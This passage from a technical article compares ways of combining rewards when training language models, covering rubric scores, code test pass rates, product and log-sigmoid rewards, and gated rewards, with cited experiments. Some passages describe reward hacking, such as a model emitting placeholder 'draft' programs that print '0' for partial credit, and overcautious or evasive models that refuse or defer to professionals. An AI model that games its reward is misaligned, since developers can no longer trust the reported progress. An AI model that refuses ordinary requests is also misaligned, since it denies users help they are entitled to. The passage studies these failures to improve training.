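He and colleagues concluded that stricter rewards gave better results. Their table supports this less firmly than the averages suggest. The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three category scores average 52.8. Its score for single requests is also 55.7, so one of the two matching figures is probably a copying error. If the category scores are right, the hybrid came last and results did not consistently improve with strictness. If the average is right, the score for single requests should be 64.3.

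The fractional reward also scored higher on carried-over instructions, 64.4 to 56.4. That category has 736 conversations, more than either of the others, and the gap is about three standard errors, so chance in the selection of test prompts probably doesn't explain it. Weighting conversations equally, instead of categories, reduces the all-or-nothing reward's overall lead from 4.5 points to 2.0. Oddly, fractional training left the model 11 points worse than before on single requests but 13 points better on carried-over instructions. Partial credit doesn't obviously explain this split, but differences between individual training runs might.

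The comparison also favors the all-or-nothing reward, because the benchmark counts a response as a success only if it meets every criterion. Only that reward trained the model on the quantity the benchmark measures. He and colleagues offer this match as one explanation for their result. Another is that fractional credit may pass on more of the judge's errors.

*Rubrics to Tokens* helps to separate the reward from the test, because it reports both kinds of score. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) compared the same two rewards on three small models and tested them on the AdvancedIF benchmark:

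| Model | All criteria met: all-or-nothing / fractional | Average share of criteria met: all-or-nothing / fractional |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.3% / 46.0% | 79.7% / 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1% / 30.9% | 72.3% / 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 35.3% / 36.3% | 73.5% / 73.5% |

The two rewards were practically tied on the average share of criteria met, where the fractional reward should have won if matching the test gave a reward a built-in advantage. On the stricter measure, the all-or-nothing reward led with two models and trailed with the third, each time by about one point, which is roughly the standard error of a single score. The larger difference that Meta found did not reappear on Meta's own benchmark, although the models and training data were different.

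In these scores, joint success is more common than multiplying the separate pass rates would suggest. Before training, Qwen3-4B met 79% of the criteria on average. If it met each criterion independently with that probability, it would meet all of them in about 18% of conversations. It met all of them in 44%, so its failures cluster in certain conversations.

On other benchmarks, the all-or-nothing reward had a clearer lead with Llama3.2-3B. On IFEval, a test with instructions that software can check, the model trained with this reward met every instruction in 76.2% of prompts, compared with 68.2% for the fractional reward and 70.6% for the original model. During training with the fractional reward, the model's success rate dropped sharply and its responses became more random. *Rubrics to Tokens* attributes this instability to ambiguous scores, since two responses that meet entirely different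 halves of a rubric get the same fractional score. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the other two models trained on the same kind of score without collapsing.

*Rubrics to Tokens* mainly proposed adding a second signal that identifies which words in a response satisfied or broke each criterion. This signal improved results on the AdvancedIF benchmark under both rewards, and the fractional version did slightly better with two of the three models. How training assigns credit within a response may matter as much as how it combines the criteria.

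### Programs that must pass every test

The most careful comparisons come from code generation, where tests score the output instead of a judge, and developers usually want programs that pass every test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three models on about 3,500 programming problems. One reward was 1 only if a program passed every test, and the other was the share of tests passed. Everything else stayed the same, including the 768 training steps and the 16 programs sampled for each problem.

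They used the group-relative algorithm for all three models. For one model they also tried leave-one-out, which compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the spread. The table shows the percentage of the test set's 403 new problems that the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Model | One attempt: all tests / share of tests | 16 attempts: all tests / share of tests |
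|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| The same, with leave-one-out | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

With one attempt, the two rewards performed about equally except on Qwen3-4B, where the all-tests reward was ahead. With 16 attempts, the all-tests reward led in all four comparisons by about two points, or roughly eight problems. Under the group-relative algorithm, the first model improved faster early on with partial credit, but the advantage faded. By the end, the two versions of that model either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems.

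Li and colleagues then investigated why the extra information didn't help. They took 392 problems for which an early version of the policy had produced no fully correct program, and got a correct program for each from a stronger model. They then applied a single small training update based on partial credit and measured whether it made the correct program more likely. On average it hardly did, because some partly correct programs pushed the policy toward the correct one, others pushed it away, and the effects largely canceled.

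The reason seems to be that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. The team had a language model sort the failed programs into those that needed only a small fix and those that took a fundamentally wrong approach. In 116 (36.5%) of the 318 problems that had both kinds, the best program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best one that needed only a small fix.

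One problem was to compute, for each position in a grid, the product of all the other numbers modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied everything into one enormous number and divided. It passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program with a more promising method but a logical error passed fewer, so partial credit favored the brute-force method, which could not lead to a full solution.

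An earlier, smaller experiment at the French company Mistral had a similar outcome. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Magistral*, trained a model with 24 billion parameters for 250 steps. When they rewarded the share of tests passed, rather than only programs that passed every test, they discarded a third as much data for lack of differences in reward, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

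Partial credit can do more damage when it is easy to earn. In *Agnostics* (2025), a small model learning the programming language Lua earned 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, and 1 for passing every test. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often wrote what it called a "draft", a program that ignored the problem and, for instance, printed only "0". Such programs would earn 0 if the model were rewarded only for passing every test.

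These experiments support all-or-nothing rewards where only complete success has value. A program that gives one wrong answer is incorrect, and all the tests for a problem check the same property, correctness. But harm comes in degrees, which a pass/fail reward ignores.

Some researchers have tried to improve partial credit rather than drop it. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that the plain share of tests passed ignores differences in difficulty, and proposes giving each test its own weight. When trained with one weighting of this kind, Li and colleagues' first model solved 40.4% of problems in one attempt and 55.3% in 16, no better than with the plain share. Their most successful compromise used partial credit for the first 256 steps and the all-tests reward after that. It scored 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the all-tests reward throughout.

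*RefineRL* (2026) uses a smoother compromise. It runs the tests in order, and the reward is the square of the share that a program passes before its first failure. A program that passes half the tests before failing earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, and one that passes nine tenths earns 0.81. Later tests therefore add more to the reward, but passing the earlier ones still earns something.

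## Products and log-sigmoid sums as graded forms of "and"

A soft conjunction pays well only when every score is high, but it has no cutoffs. The simplest one multiplies the scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

For the question about keyless cars, the full answer (A) earns 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20, the flat refusal (B) earns 0.10 and the general answer (C) earns 0.48. The group-relative advantages are −0.37, −0.99 and +1.37, so the update favors only C. The clumsy compromise (D), with 0.5 on both scores, earns 0.25. This ranks D above both A and B, which no weighted sum can do. D still earns less than C, whereas an all-or-nothing reward with cutoffs of 0.5 gives both the same reward. A policy that mixes A and B also earns less than D, because its average reward is at most 0.20.

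The value of improving one score depends on the other:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial h} = s \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial s} = h$$

When the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, an extra 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.10 to the reward of a perfectly safe response, but only 0.01 if the safety score is 0.1. At that safety score, raising helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the reward from 0.01 to 0.05, a gain of 0.04, while an equally weighted sum would add 0.20.

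The product also suits a developer who would accept a drop in safety from 1.0 to 0.9 but not one from 0.3 to 0.2 better than a sum does. A response has to become 11% more helpful to make up for the first drop and 50% more helpful to make up for the second, which is impossible if its helpfulness is already above 0.67.

Multiplying has its own problems. A earns twice as much as B, so a policy that produced only these two responses would learn to give thieves detailed instructions. Doubling every safety score leaves the advantages unchanged, so the units don't matter as they do in a sum, but where each scale starts does. If the safety judge gives only scores between 0.8 and 1, as in the earlier example, A earns 0.84 and C only 0.58. Negative scores are worse, because two of them multiply to a positive reward.

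### OpenAI's safe-completions

OpenAI used this product to train GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The company had trained earlier models, such as o3, to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request, which made their behavior depend heavily on wording. For example, when two prompts asked for the same specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

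The new reward is the product of two judges' scores for the content of the response. The safety judge gives 1 to a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and a score in between to a borderline or minor one. The helpfulness judge gives a single score, which can be high if the response is either directly or indirectly helpful. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying goals and well-being in another way, for instance by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

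OpenAI's policy covers a question much like the one about keyless cars. It allows a broad overview of commonly known methods that car thieves use, but not detailed, actionable help. If the safety judge treats A as a definite violation, A earns 0, less than the flat refusal, B, which removes one of the problems above. Counting indirect helpfulness also rewards the model for improving the refusal. If B included a reason for refusing and told owners how to protect their cars, the judge might raise its helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.5. B would then earn 0.50, slightly more than C. So the formula alone doesn't favor a partial answer over a good refusal, and the outcome depends on how the helpfulness judge compares them.

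Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models with the same architecture and the same training, except that one had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. In the main test, a reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Compared with the matching refusal-trained model, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones, although it did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity.

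Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, where the average score for safe responses increased by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety information scores 2 and useful alternatives score 3. Much of the gain therefore probably came from refusals that added the kind of help the new reward encouraged.

Human reviewers compared responses to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behavior, with three to five reviewers per comparison. They judged for themselves what was safe, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

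| Human judgment | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons judged more helpful | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers rated responses clearly unsafe, rather than borderline, a third less often for the safe-completion model than for its matched counterpart, and half as often for GPT-5 as for o3.

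The team also had a grading model rate the severity of unsafe responses to 620 prompts related to biological risks. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses, so serious failures became rarer overall. A graded safety score could well reduce severity, because a minor violation keeps part of the reward and a severe one loses all of it. But other things also changed between o3 and GPT-5, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward. In the matched pair, safety on these prompts was about equal and helpfulness rose by half a point.

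None of this tests a product against a sum, because the baseline was refusal training. The supervised training before reinforcement learning also changed, from teaching the model to comply or refuse to teaching it to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer within the limits of the policy, and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behavior to focus on whether a response would make harm materially easier. A weighted sum of the same two scores, with the same examples and policy, might have done equally well.

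### Products compared with sums

A product is only as graded as the scores being multiplied. If the safety judge gives only 0 or 1, the reward is the helpfulness score for safe responses and zero for the rest. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) argue in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that ordinary safety classifiers come close to this, since their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. They trained a reward model on stricter and more lenient versions of the same safety rule, so that its score would reflect how serious a violation is.

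*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) multiplies the safety of a model's reasoning by a score for how early the reasoning recognizes a harmful request, so reasoning that never recognizes it scores zero. *C-MORAL* (2026), a study of molecule design, considers the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, which ranks responses in the same order as the product. It rejects the ordinary average because a model can maximize one easy property of a molecule while ruining another.

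Direct comparisons with sums are few and don't show a large difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write good responses that also differ from one another. They tried both multiplying and adding a quality score and a diversity score, standardizing the scores before adding them.

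| Measure | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 53.2% | 55.2% |
| ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| ArenaHard win rate, hard prompts | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| Distinct responses per prompt on NoveltyBench | 5.23 | 5.49 |

The ArenaHard differences are well within the margins of error. Li and colleagues chose the product mainly for convenience, because it needs no mixing weights or correction for different scales.

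A comparison that includes safety prompts looks more favorable to products but is harder to interpret. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the square root of the product of two "welfare" scores, one for the user and one for the model. They report 7.2% more "social welfare" than the baselines, but they define it as that same square root, so this reward had a built-in advantage. Their other measures are more useful. On 300 safety prompts, the model trained on the product responded appropriately to 97.3%, and one trained on an equally weighted sum to 94.3%, a difference of nine prompts. Yet a separate score for answer quality on the same prompts was 0.98 for the product and 0.61 for the sum, a gap that is hard to reconcile with such similar rates of appropriate responses. Safety was also part of answer quality, which counted toward both welfare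 scores, so the experiment never multiplied helpfulness by safety.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) combined scores for about a dozen principles, such as factuality and toxicity, in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the geometric mean and the lowest score. In tests on GPT-2-medium, a very small model even then, the resulting policies differed by amounts indistinguishable from noise. Part of the reason may be that some of the scores were strongly correlated, since the choice of rule matters only for responses that do well on one score and badly on another.

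### From preference scores to probabilities

Scores from reward models trained on people's choices aren't suitable for multiplying, because they can be negative and their zero is arbitrary. Adding the same number to every response's score for a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) starts from what training should achieve and derives a way to combine such scores.

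They first choose a reference response for each criterion and call a response good on that criterion if people would prefer it to the reference. For a response with a score of rᵢ on criterion i, the usual formula for predicted preferences gives the probability of being good:

$$p_i = \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is called the sigmoid.

The goal is a policy that behaves like the starting model, except that its responses are good on every criterion. One could get such a policy without any training by sampling a response from the starting model, keeping it with a probability equal to its chance of being good on everything, and otherwise trying again. If π₀(y) is the starting model's probability for response y, the new probabilities are

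$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,P(\text{all good} \mid y)$$

where ∝ means "proportional to". Training does something similar. When the objective is a reward u minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

If u is the logarithm of P(all good), the two policies are the same at β = 1. With a smaller β, training favors the good responses more strongly, and at β = 0.5, for example, it squares P(all good).

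The last step is to calculate P(all good) from the separate probabilities. Wang and colleagues assume that the judgments are independent given the prompt and the response. The joint probability is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}})$$

The rule subtracts the reference score from each reward, takes the log-sigmoid of each difference and adds the results. Because the terms are log-probabilities, their sum ranks responses by the product of the probabilities.

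Suppose one response has a 0.9 probability of being good on each of two criteria, and another has probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. In raw scores, the first is 2.2 points above the reference on both criteria, while the second is 0.2 below it on one and 4.6 above it on the other. A plain sum gives both responses about 4.4. A log-sigmoid sum gives the log of the joint probability, which is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. At β = 1, training with this sum multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 1.8.

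The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an already good response. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the response ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1% more likely under log-sigmoid scores. A reward model probably can't make such fine distinctions reliably, so rewarding them heavily makes reward hacking more likely.

### When judgments are not independent

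The independence assumption is that, for any given response, judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent. The two can still be correlated across responses, as they plainly are. The joint probability can't be calculated without some assumption of this kind, because each reward model was trained on only one criterion.

The assumption fails when both judgments depend on something the text leaves open. Some readers of the full answer about keyless cars will imagine a worried owner and call it helpful and harmless. Others will imagine a thief and might call it neither. If readers are evenly divided, the response has a 0.5 probability of being good on each criterion and a 0.5 probability of being good on both, but multiplying the two separate probabilities gives 0.25.

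Overlapping criteria cause a similar error. If a developer adds a second safety judge that always agrees with the first, the rule squares the safety probability, even though the second judge adds no new information. A long rubric with several questions about the same fault can give that fault far more influence than the developer intended. Judges' scores can also be dependent because the judges make the same mistakes.

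### Reference values in place of weights

A developer can still give one criterion more influence than another by moving the references. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so an extra raw point on a criterion is worth the probability that the response is not yet good on it. Extra points therefore count for more on the criteria where the response is weaker. For the response with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99, a point is worth 0.55 on the weaker criterion and 0.01 on the stronger one.

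Raising the reference for a criterion lowers every response's chance of being counted as good on that criterion and increases the reward for improving on it. If a response scores one point above the helpfulness reference, it has a 0.73 chance of being good, and the reward rises at a rate of about 0.27 per additional point. If the developer raises the reference by two points, the chance falls to 0.27 and the rate rises to 0.73.

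If the reference is too high, responses fall far below it, where the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line and the rule acts almost like an ordinary sum. At β = 1, training then favors a response three points below the reference on both criteria by a factor of only 1.25 over one that is five points below on one and one point below on the other. If the reference is too low, nearly every response counts as good and there is little left to learn.

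When Wang and colleagues trained for harmlessness alone, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. Such a refusal would be far too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that goal they used an estimate of the score that 85% of the starting model's own responses to the prompt would fall below. When they combined the two goals, they picked lower references, partly by looking at which weights had worked best in a plain sum. Choosing references therefore takes as much judgment as choosing weights. But a developer can read a reference response and decide whether it is good enough, while a weight of 0.6 is harder to judge.

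### Tests of the transformation

The experiments in that paper used models that were small even for 2024. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the reward models had 220 million parameters. The preference data came from the helpfulness and harmlessness sets published by Bai and colleagues. For the baseline, the team tried weights on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best results, so the comparison is fairly demanding.

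A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the plain sum at every level of KL divergence. It also did better without training, when the team sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest combined score. The advantage appeared even when the policy had moved very little from the starting model and had little opportunity for reward hacking, so the "and" effect seems to be real. At high divergence, the plain sum's results got worse and the gap grew much wider.

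The test favored the transformed sum because it measured success on both criteria, which that sum is designed to maximize. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. Training on one goal at a time gave a more concrete result. The policy trained on raw harmlessness scores often told users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, as Bai and colleagues' early models had. The policy trained on the transformed reward gave this advice much less often.

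Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, tested a related rule on Gemma 2B, another small Google model. They transformed the harmlessness score but not the helpfulness score. The harmlessness reward grew logarithmically above a threshold and fell by two points for each point lost below it. They compared this with the plain sum of the two scores and had a larger model judge the responses. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the transformed reward won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, the two methods were nearly even, with the transformed reward winning 52%.

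Two details weaken this result. The team tuned the settings of its own rule but gave the plain sum fixed equal weights, so a different weight might have closed some of the gap. And when they removed the double penalty below the threshold, the helpfulness win rate fell from 52% to 7% because the model became evasive. Unstable training seems a likelier cause of this than the formula, because without the double penalty, harmlessness never counts for more than it does in the plain sum, so the policy should have had less incentive to be evasive. That instability could have affected the main comparison too.

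### Averaging products and averaging logarithms

A logarithm preserves order, so the product of the probabilities and the sum of their logarithms rank any set of responses the same way. Training on one still gives a different policy from training on the other, because training maximizes the average reward, which depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order.

The KL penalty makes the difference visible with a single prompt. Suppose the starting model gives A, B and C equal probability, and treat the helpfulness and safety scores as probabilities of being good. With β = 1, the best policies are these:

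| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, h·s | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Sum of logarithms, log h + log s | 26% | 13% | 62% |

Only the sum of logarithms gives the distribution that Wang and colleagues were aiming for. As β approaches zero, both rewards lead to a policy that always gives C.

When averaged across prompts, the product and its logarithm can rank two policies differently. Suppose one policy's responses have a 0.9 chance of being good on everything for half the prompts and a 0.1 chance for the other half, while a second policy's have a 0.45 chance on every prompt. The average product is higher for the first policy (0.50 versus 0.45), but the average logarithm is higher for the second (−0.80 versus −1.20). The average product is the overall rate of joint success, so a gain of 0.1 counts equally wherever it occurs. The average logarithm depends on proportional gains, so raising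 a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth nearly four times as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6.

This makes the logarithm suitable for a developer who worries most about the worst responses. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so one very bad response can dominate a group. If four responses have joint probabilities of 0.001, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, using the product as the reward gives the three better ones group-relative advantages of +0.11, +0.55 and +0.99. Using the logarithm gives them +0.50, +0.58 and +0.65. The logarithm's update strongly discourages the bad response but barely distinguishes between the other three.

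In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared a probability with its logarithm on a single reward. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, a widely used algorithm in which a second network, the critic, predicts rewards. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model to the starting model, after adjusting for length.

| Reward in training | Win rate |
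|---|---|
| Raw reward model score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6% |
| Sigmoid of the centered score | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid prevented the near-total collapse that the raw score caused, but the model still ended up slightly worse than before training. Its reward kept rising during training while its win rate fell, which is reward hacking. Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded, because very large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable. The log-sigmoid is always negative and has no lower bound, unlike the sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1.

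The two versions also used different references. The sigmoid version compared each response with ten responses from the starting model and averaged the results, while the log-sigmoid version used an estimate of the 85th percentile. This higher reference leaves more responses on the nearly straight part of the curve. The sigmoid had a smaller advantage over the raw score with the group-relative algorithm, which has no critic, than with PPO, so part of the log-sigmoid's poor performance may also be specific to PPO.

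## Gates that make one reward depend on another

A gate pays one reward only if another has reached a threshold. If reward k depends on reward l in this way, the total is

$$R = r_l + w\,g\,r_k$$

where w is the weight on the gated reward, and g is 1 if reward l reaches the threshold t and 0 if it doesn't. An all-or-nothing reward pays nothing unless both goals succeed. A gate still pays for l alone, so it sets a priority between the goals.

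Suppose a developer wants short, correct solutions to math problems and pays for brevity only if the answer is correct. With equal weights, the rules pay as follows:

| | Short | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Sum 2, gate 2, all-or-nothing 1 | Sum 1, gate 1, all-or-nothing 0 |
| Wrong | Sum 1, gate 0, all-or-nothing 0 | Sum 0, gate 0, all-or-nothing 0 |

A sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one. If a group contains one answer of each type (short correct, long correct, short wrong and long wrong), the long correct answer has an advantage of 0 under the sum, +0.30 under the gate and −0.58 under the all-or-nothing reward, so only the gate reinforces it.

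This matters most when the gated goal is the easier one. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy that can either guess or work carefully. In its illustrative example, a guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time, while careful work is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time.

| Average reward | Guess | Careful work |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
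| Gate | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| All-or-nothing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

They prove that, from any starting policy, an idealized version of the group-relative algorithm without sampling noise ends up always guessing under the sum and always working carefully under the gate. The proof for the sum assumes equal weights. Halving the weight on brevity would also make careful work the better choice in this example (0.96 against 0.60), but in the team's experiments lower weights only delayed the collapse. After training on the sum, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 22% of problems in at least one of four attempts. After training with the gate, it solved 58%, and its responses were still 44% shorter than those of a model trained only for correctness.

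A gate isn't enough by itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training a tool-using model, found that replacing a correctness gate with a linear sum made results worse. But the worst of all the reward structures it compared was a gate whose weight stayed constant instead of adapting during training.

### Strict priority

In its most extreme form, a gate gives one reward strict priority over another. Researchers call this lexicographic priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines this priority for whole policies. The policy must maximize the average of the first reward, and the second reward decides only among the policies that do so. The paper extends an algorithm that Gábor and colleagues published in 1998.

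An ordinary gate is less strict because training maximizes an average. At w = 1, a policy whose answers are correct 90% of the time and never short earns 0.9, while one whose answers are correct 80% of the time and always short earns 1.6. The gate therefore favors the second policy, even though correctness is the priority and that policy is correct less often. The first policy wins only if w is below 0.125. In the limit as w approaches zero, no gain in brevity can make up for any loss of correctness.

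Strict priority is usually too rigid for graded scores. If safety comes first in the question about keyless cars, the flat refusal (B) beats the general answer (C) because B scores 1.0 on safety and C scores 0.8. Skalse and colleagues soften this by allowing a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, B and C are both safe enough, and C wins on helpfulness. Unlike a fixed limit on harm, this method doesn't require the developer to know in advance what level of safety the policy can reach.

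*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which a single number cannot express a strict priority, so representing the preference requires an ordered list of numbers. In a weighted sum, for example, some gain in helpfulness can outweigh a small enough loss of safety, however large the weight on safety.

The formal method closest to a gate is strict priority with thresholds, in which a goal counts as satisfied once it reaches a set level. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods were heuristics without guarantees, and that agents trained with them sometimes failed to reach their goal. The problem arises in long sequences of decisions, where the usual way of breaking the problem into single steps no longer works, so it is less of a concern when a judge scores a whole response once.

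Thresholds can also reverse the intended priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026), which trains a model to propose scientific ideas, uses five primary and four secondary criteria. Under its published formula, a proposal that meets at least four primary criteria earns one point for each primary criterion it meets, and any other proposal earns one point for every criterion it meets, primary or secondary. A perfect proposal earns 5, while one that meets three primary criteria and all four secondary ones earns 7. If the second proposal also met a fourth primary criterion, its reward would drop to 4. A gate that added the secondary points only when a proposal met at least four primary criteria would avoid this.

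### NVIDIA's experiment with a length limit

*GDPO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, contains the most detailed comparison of gates and weights. NVIDIA's team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on competition math problems for 500 steps. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens (word fragments) earned a length reward of 1, multiplied by a weight. In the gated version, a response earned the length reward only if its answer was correct.

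Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, followed by the share of responses that broke the length limit. Per-reward normalization divides each reward by its own spread before adding the rewards together.

| Length reward | Weight | Ordinary normalization | Per-reward normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Plain | 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
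| Plain | 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |
| Gated | 1.0 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.5 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Before training, the model scored 55.4% and broke the limit 85.6% of the time.

Halving the weight on the plain length reward barely changed how often the model broke the limit, and only cutting it to a quarter had a clear effect. Part of the reason may be that, under ordinary normalization, a weight cancels out when only one reward varies within a group. If all 16 responses to a problem are wrong, they differ only in length, so the short ones get the same positive advantage at any weight. With the gate, all 16 earn zero, so the problem no longer trains the model to be brief.

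At full weight, the gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points under ordinary normalization and 4.6 points under per-reward normalization, but it also let many more responses break the limit. Comparing the gate with smaller plain weights is a fairer test. Under ordinary normalization, a plain weight of 0.25 matched the full-weight gate's 53.3% accuracy, with 4.9% of responses over the limit instead of 29.2%. Under per-reward normalization, the gate scored three points higher than any plain weight, but its violation rate was about eight points higher than that of the 0.25 weight.

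A three-point difference on AIME 2024 is only about one problem in 30, so it helps to look at the averages over all five of the team's math tests. Under ordinary normalization, the full-weight gate left average accuracy at 68.3% and raised violations from 0.9% to 10.7%. Under per-reward normalization, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4% and violations from 0.2% to 4.9%. The case for the gate is therefore much stronger when each reward is normalized separately.

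The gate did make the weight easier to use under ordinary normalization. Each cut in the weight on the gated reward raised AIME violations, from 29.2% to 38.3%, then 43.8%, then 51.2%. Under per-reward normalization, nearly all the rise came with the first cut, from 1.0 to 0.75.

### Which goal should be the gate

One lesson from correctness and brevity probably carries over to helpfulness and harmlessness. When one goal is much easier than the other, a policy can maximize the easy reward first over a wide range of weights. For a harmful or ambiguous request, harmlessness is the easy goal because a flat refusal achieves it.

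Choosing a gate is less simple in safety training than in mathematics. In mathematics, correctness is both the more important goal and the harder one, and both are reasons to make it the gate. In safety training, importance and difficulty favor different gates. A developer who cares most about preventing harm would make safety the gate, while one who wants to stop the policy from settling for the easier safety reward would choose helpfulness.

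The table scores the three responses to the car question, using a threshold of 0.5 and equal weights. "Unpaid" means that the safety score determines whether a response earns its helpfulness score but adds nothing to the reward.

| Response | Safety gate, paid | Safety gate, unpaid | Helpfulness gate, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full answer | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B: flat refusal | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
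| C: general answer | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

C gets the highest reward under all three rules, but the advantages of the other two responses vary widely. When passing the safety gate itself adds reward, the refusal has an advantage of +0.39, so the update makes refusing more likely. Without that added reward, its advantage is −0.51. The helpfulness gate discourages refusal even more strongly, but it gives the full answer an advantage of +0.52.

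A helpfulness gate works even worse when a request has no safe and useful answer, such as a request for help robbing a bank. It rewards a detailed plan for being helpful and gives a refusal no credit for being safe. A safety gate that gives no reward for safety itself avoids both problems, because it gives unsafe content no reward and a bare refusal little. The product reward that Yuan and colleagues used for GPT-5 is the same as this gate when the safety judge gives only 0 or 1.

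In practice, developers do reward responses just for passing the gate. In SafeSearch, the experiment with search agents described earlier, a safe but useless answer to a harmful request scored 2.5 points above the worst outcome, and the best outcome scored 5.5 points above it.

Li and colleagues propose choosing the gate by experiment. They train the policy briefly on each reward alone and use the reward that changes the policy least as the gate, because they expect an easily exploited reward to cause large changes. This method picked correctness in all their tests on mathematics and programming. In safety training it might well pick helpfulness, because training for harmlessness alone pushes a policy toward refusing everything. The test measures how easily a policy can exploit a reward, so it doesn't show how much the goal should count.

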